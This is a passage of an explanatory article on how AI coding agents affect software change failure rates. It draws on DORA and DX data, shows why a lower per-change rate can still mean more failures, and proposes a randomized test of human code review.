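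DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that DORA measured the effects in standard deviations. This shows how a team compares with the others in the survey, but it doesn't translate into a number of extra failures. The survey also came too early to reveal much about agents. A technology writer interviewed in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) points out that 61% of the developers surveyed had never interacted with an agent.

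DORA is not running its annual survey in 2026, so there is no new edition to update the result. It announced this around the start of September, as Circei (2026) reported in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*. DORA plans to do more qualitative and observational research, and wants to move faster than a yearly survey allows.

In May, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) describes the report's financial model, in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. These figures are modeled, so they shouldn't be quoted as a measured effect of AI.

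DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, found in its *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* that change failure rates had become more volatile in 2026. Many organisations now see swings of 3 percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. Developers found code easier to maintain but had less confidence in their changes, although these two measures usually move together. DX concludes that AI amplified the volatility but didn't create it.

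Failure rates can become more volatile without rising on average. A company whose rate falls from 4% to 1% adds as much to the volatility as one whose rate rises from 4% to 7%. Chance also produces large swings when releases are few. If a team makes 50 releases a month, each with a constant 4% risk of failure, its monthly rate would differ from 4% by more than 3 percentage points about 27% of the time. Such a team would need to combine several months of data to tell a real deterioration from bad luck.

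### A better rate can mean more failures

The number of failures that customers experience depends on how often a company releases software as well as on how often a release fails.

| Situation | Releases a month | Change failure rate | Failures a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before agents | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| More releases, each less likely to fail | 200 | 4% | 8 |
| Fewer releases, each more likely to fail | 50 | 8% | 4 |

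In the second row, the engineering team can correctly report better quality per release while the support desk handles 60% more failures. Similarly, Honeycomb's incidents rose in the first quarter of 2026 even though its incidents per pull request fell.

Some companies are merging so many more changes that the total number of failures is hard to hold down. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day by September, according to a company statement quoted by Coelho's interviewee. With 12 times as many changes, the failure rate per change would have to fall by about 92% to keep the number of failures constant.

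The change failure rate also depends on how many changes a team puts in each release. Suppose one change in 20 is faulty, and faults occur independently. A release with ten changes has about a 40% chance of including at least one fault, while a release with one change has a 5% chance. A team that switches from ten changes per release to one would therefore lower its change failure rate without writing better code. Separately, smaller releases make faults easier to find and undo.

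A company therefore needs to know both the rate and the total number of failures, along with how long each one lasted and how many customers it affected. Twill's four hotfixes in November were few beside 931 merged pull requests, but that ratio wouldn't matter to a customer who couldn't use the site.

### The experiment that would help most

The studies of individual code changes all use public projects, and most cover models that are now old. The pull requests in Kraishan's study date from July 2025 or earlier, and even Xia and Miller's data end in May 2026. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes, but developers may trust them with harder work and check it less. The evidence from companies is more recent but comes mainly from surveys and from firms that sell measurement tools.

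None of these studies varied the quality checks, which is a more serious gap for anyone designing them. The studies compare agents with people, or projects before and after they adopted agents, so they can't show whether a human review, an AI review or a fail-first test prevents more failures.

A company could test this by randomly assigning low-risk agent changes to two groups. Both would go through the usual automated tests, but only one would get a human review. After 90 days, someone who didn't know which group each change belonged to would count the failures traced to it.

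If review cut the share of changes that fail from 6% to 4%, the company would need about 1,900 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Twill's November pace, that would take about four months. For failures a tenth as common, it would need around 19,500 changes in each group, or about three and a half years at the same pace. Only companies that merge thousands of changes a month could learn quickly whether review prevents their rarer failures, which are often the most serious.
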